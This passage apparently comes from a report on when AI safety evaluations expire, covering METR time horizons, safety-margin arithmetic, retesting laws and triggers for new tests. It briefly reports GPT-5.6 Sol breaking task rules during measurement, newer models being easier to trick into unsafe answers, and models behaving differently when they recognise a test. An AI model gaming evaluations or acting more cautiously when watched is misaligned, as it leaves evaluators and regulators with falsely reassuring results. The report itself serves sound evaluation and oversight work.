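| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | about 12 hours |
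| GPT-5.4 | March | 5.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 11.3 hours |

These horizons aren't directly comparable with the ceiling, because METR changed its task suite in January 2026. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it at about 15 to 21 hours on the new suite.

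The two OpenAI models measured before the deadline had horizons less than half as long as the maximum METR had allowed for, even without this adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol was also below that maximum two months after the deadline, although its figure is far less certain because the model broke the rules so often.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the original ceiling in April, the month the ceiling was calculated for. It may also have exceeded the adjusted one, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The forecast covered only OpenAI, so this doesn't refute it, but the ceiling would probably have been wrong as a limit for AI in general.

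The task suite that METR used in November could barely have tested METR's own forecast. METR calculated that a hypothetical agent matching the best real agent on each task would have a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15.6 hours without the faulty tasks. An OpenAI model with a horizon close to that ceiling would therefore have been hard to measure.

### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin allows for improvements that people may make to a model after the test. The evaluator estimates how much later scaffolds and further training could raise the score, adds this estimate and the margin of error to the measured score, and compares the total with the level considered dangerous.

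Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test, and experts consider a score of 65% dangerous. The evaluator expects better scaffolds to add 8 points over the next six months and further training to add 7.

| Part of the estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 |
| Margin of error | 6 |
| Better scaffolds within six months | 8 |
| Further training within six months | 7 |
| Total | 61 |
| Danger threshold | 65 |

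The total is below the threshold of 65, so the company could rely on the result for six months. If the two gains together add 2.5 points a month, the total reaches the threshold and the result expires after (65 − 46)/2.5, or about 7.6 months. If the gains come twice as fast, the result expires after 3.8 months.

The gain from scaffolds is usually the least reliable number in this calculation. A better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 29 points, and a gain that large would bring the total in the example to 82. A company that hasn't tried good scaffolds should do so before it calculates a margin, because users may already be able to get the missing points.

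Adding the gains also assumes they are independent. The sum is too high if further training teaches a model to do what a scaffold had been doing for it.

### Models that anyone can improve

A margin has to cover whatever users can do with a model before the next test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a company can estimate this by hiring testers at least as capable as the people they stand in for. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

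This approach fails when the company publishes the trained model, because no team can stand in for everyone who might improve it. Redwood Research proposes forecasting the improvements and rerunning the tests periodically as scaffolds and training methods advance. Each test then only has to account for improvements made before the next one. If the model stays secure on the company's own servers, the company can respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

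A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Retesting can still warn others about new dangers, but the original margin has to cover all the years people might use the model. In the example, the total reaches the danger threshold after 7.6 months, so the developer could justify an open release only if it had good reason to think that the gains would level off or that the threshold would rise as defences improved.

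### What the rules say about testing again

METR (2026) summarises the main laws for developers of frontier models and the EU's code of practice.

| Rule | What requires a new assessment or report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of each new frontier model, then at least every six months for the company's most capable models | EU enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A public report for each new frontier model or "substantially updated" version, and a summary of risks from internal use every three months | In force since January 2026 |
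| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The European code exempts a new model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable earlier model. A company needs some evidence about the new model before it can claim this exemption, and a bridging test would provide some without a full evaluation.

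The uncertain term in the American laws is "substantially updated". METR's summary gives no measure of how large an update has to be to count. GPT-5.6 Sol changed in August but kept its name, and a company could argue that such an update was minor.

The state laws also leave most decisions about testing to the companies. A company's public report has to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. The company has to follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The Illinois audits will check whether companies followed the required procedures, not whether their models are safe. A company could therefore retest on schedule with a poor test and still pass its audit.

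#### The companies' own rules

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies. Early versions linked new tests to "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. All three companies have since revised these policies.

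OpenAI has recently been assessing even fairly small updates. The table of contents for its August document on the updated GPT-5.6 models lists sections on their biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

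Two months later, OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. No model the company had previously released had met it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as saying that it had also found the new models easier to trick into unsafe answers and had adjusted when they refuse. Anyone relying on the September results would have missed both changes.

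Anthropic has a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August 2026 risk report said its models hadn't reached it. METR then examined internal data for 11 weeks and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

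Anthropic's August conclusion lasted about three months. The redactions in METR's assessment make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the conclusion was already wrong in August or became wrong later. Anthropic's rule includes a kind of safety margin because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

### Dates, capability jumps and configuration changes

Repeating evaluations on fixed dates catches improvements that happen without any change to the model, as when users get better at prompting, researchers publish new scaffolds, or attackers share ways around safeguards. It also prevents a company from avoiding a test by calling its latest update minor.

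The right interval between tests depends on the pace of progress. At the 2026 rate, the frontier time horizon more than triples between tests six months apart. A thorough assessment can take up much of that interval. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and at the 2026 rate horizons would have grown by about 60% in that time.

Testing after a capability jump focuses effort on the models most likely to be dangerous. If a model is no better than its predecessor at anything relevant, evaluators will probably learn little from a full evaluation. But they have to measure a model's abilities to know whether these have jumped. METR's earlier report on GPT-5 covered future models as long as they improved no more than GPT-5 had over OpenAI's o3. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR dropped this definition as circular and used a period of time instead.

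Quick tests, like the short attempts that Jorgensen and colleagues used, can partly solve this problem. Computing power is another signal, and it doesn't depend on test results. But a rule based on training compute would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3, which came from OpenAI's context settings.

Configuration changes are the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows when it changes a checkpoint, tool or safeguard and can test the new version before anyone uses it. Even a new checkpoint of the same model can perform very differently. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer checkpoint that became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A government that relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the model.

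Companies update scaffolds such as Codex so often that a rule requiring a full evaluation after each release would be impossible to follow. A developer could instead run a small set of tasks automatically after every change and start a larger evaluation if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. This approach would still miss dangers that arise as users become more skilled.

Each trigger misses something that another would catch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining them. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals, review major changes when they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts of the product automatically. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to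 lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds.

For example, METR lists a statement from OpenAI that it didn't let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max access or carry out security-critical work without some human oversight. Under the proposal, the finding would lapse on the day that changed, even if the six months weren't over. But outsiders wouldn't know unless OpenAI told them or gave auditors continuing access.

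### When the same test no longer works

Both a test and its results can become outdated. By June 2026, METR's task suite could no longer give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. A new test was due, but METR had to extrapolate from the long-term trend and rely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. On that basis, it concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

Harder tasks help, but they make new results less comparable with old ones. When METR revised its suite, it re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had to estimate how long the others would take them. Keeping some old tasks in a new suite lets evaluators measure how much of a change in score comes from the change of suite.

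Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, repeating last year's safety test could give a reassuring result even if the model has become more dangerous. Evaluators can look for this by adding tasks that closely resemble ordinary use and comparing the model's behaviour on the two sets.
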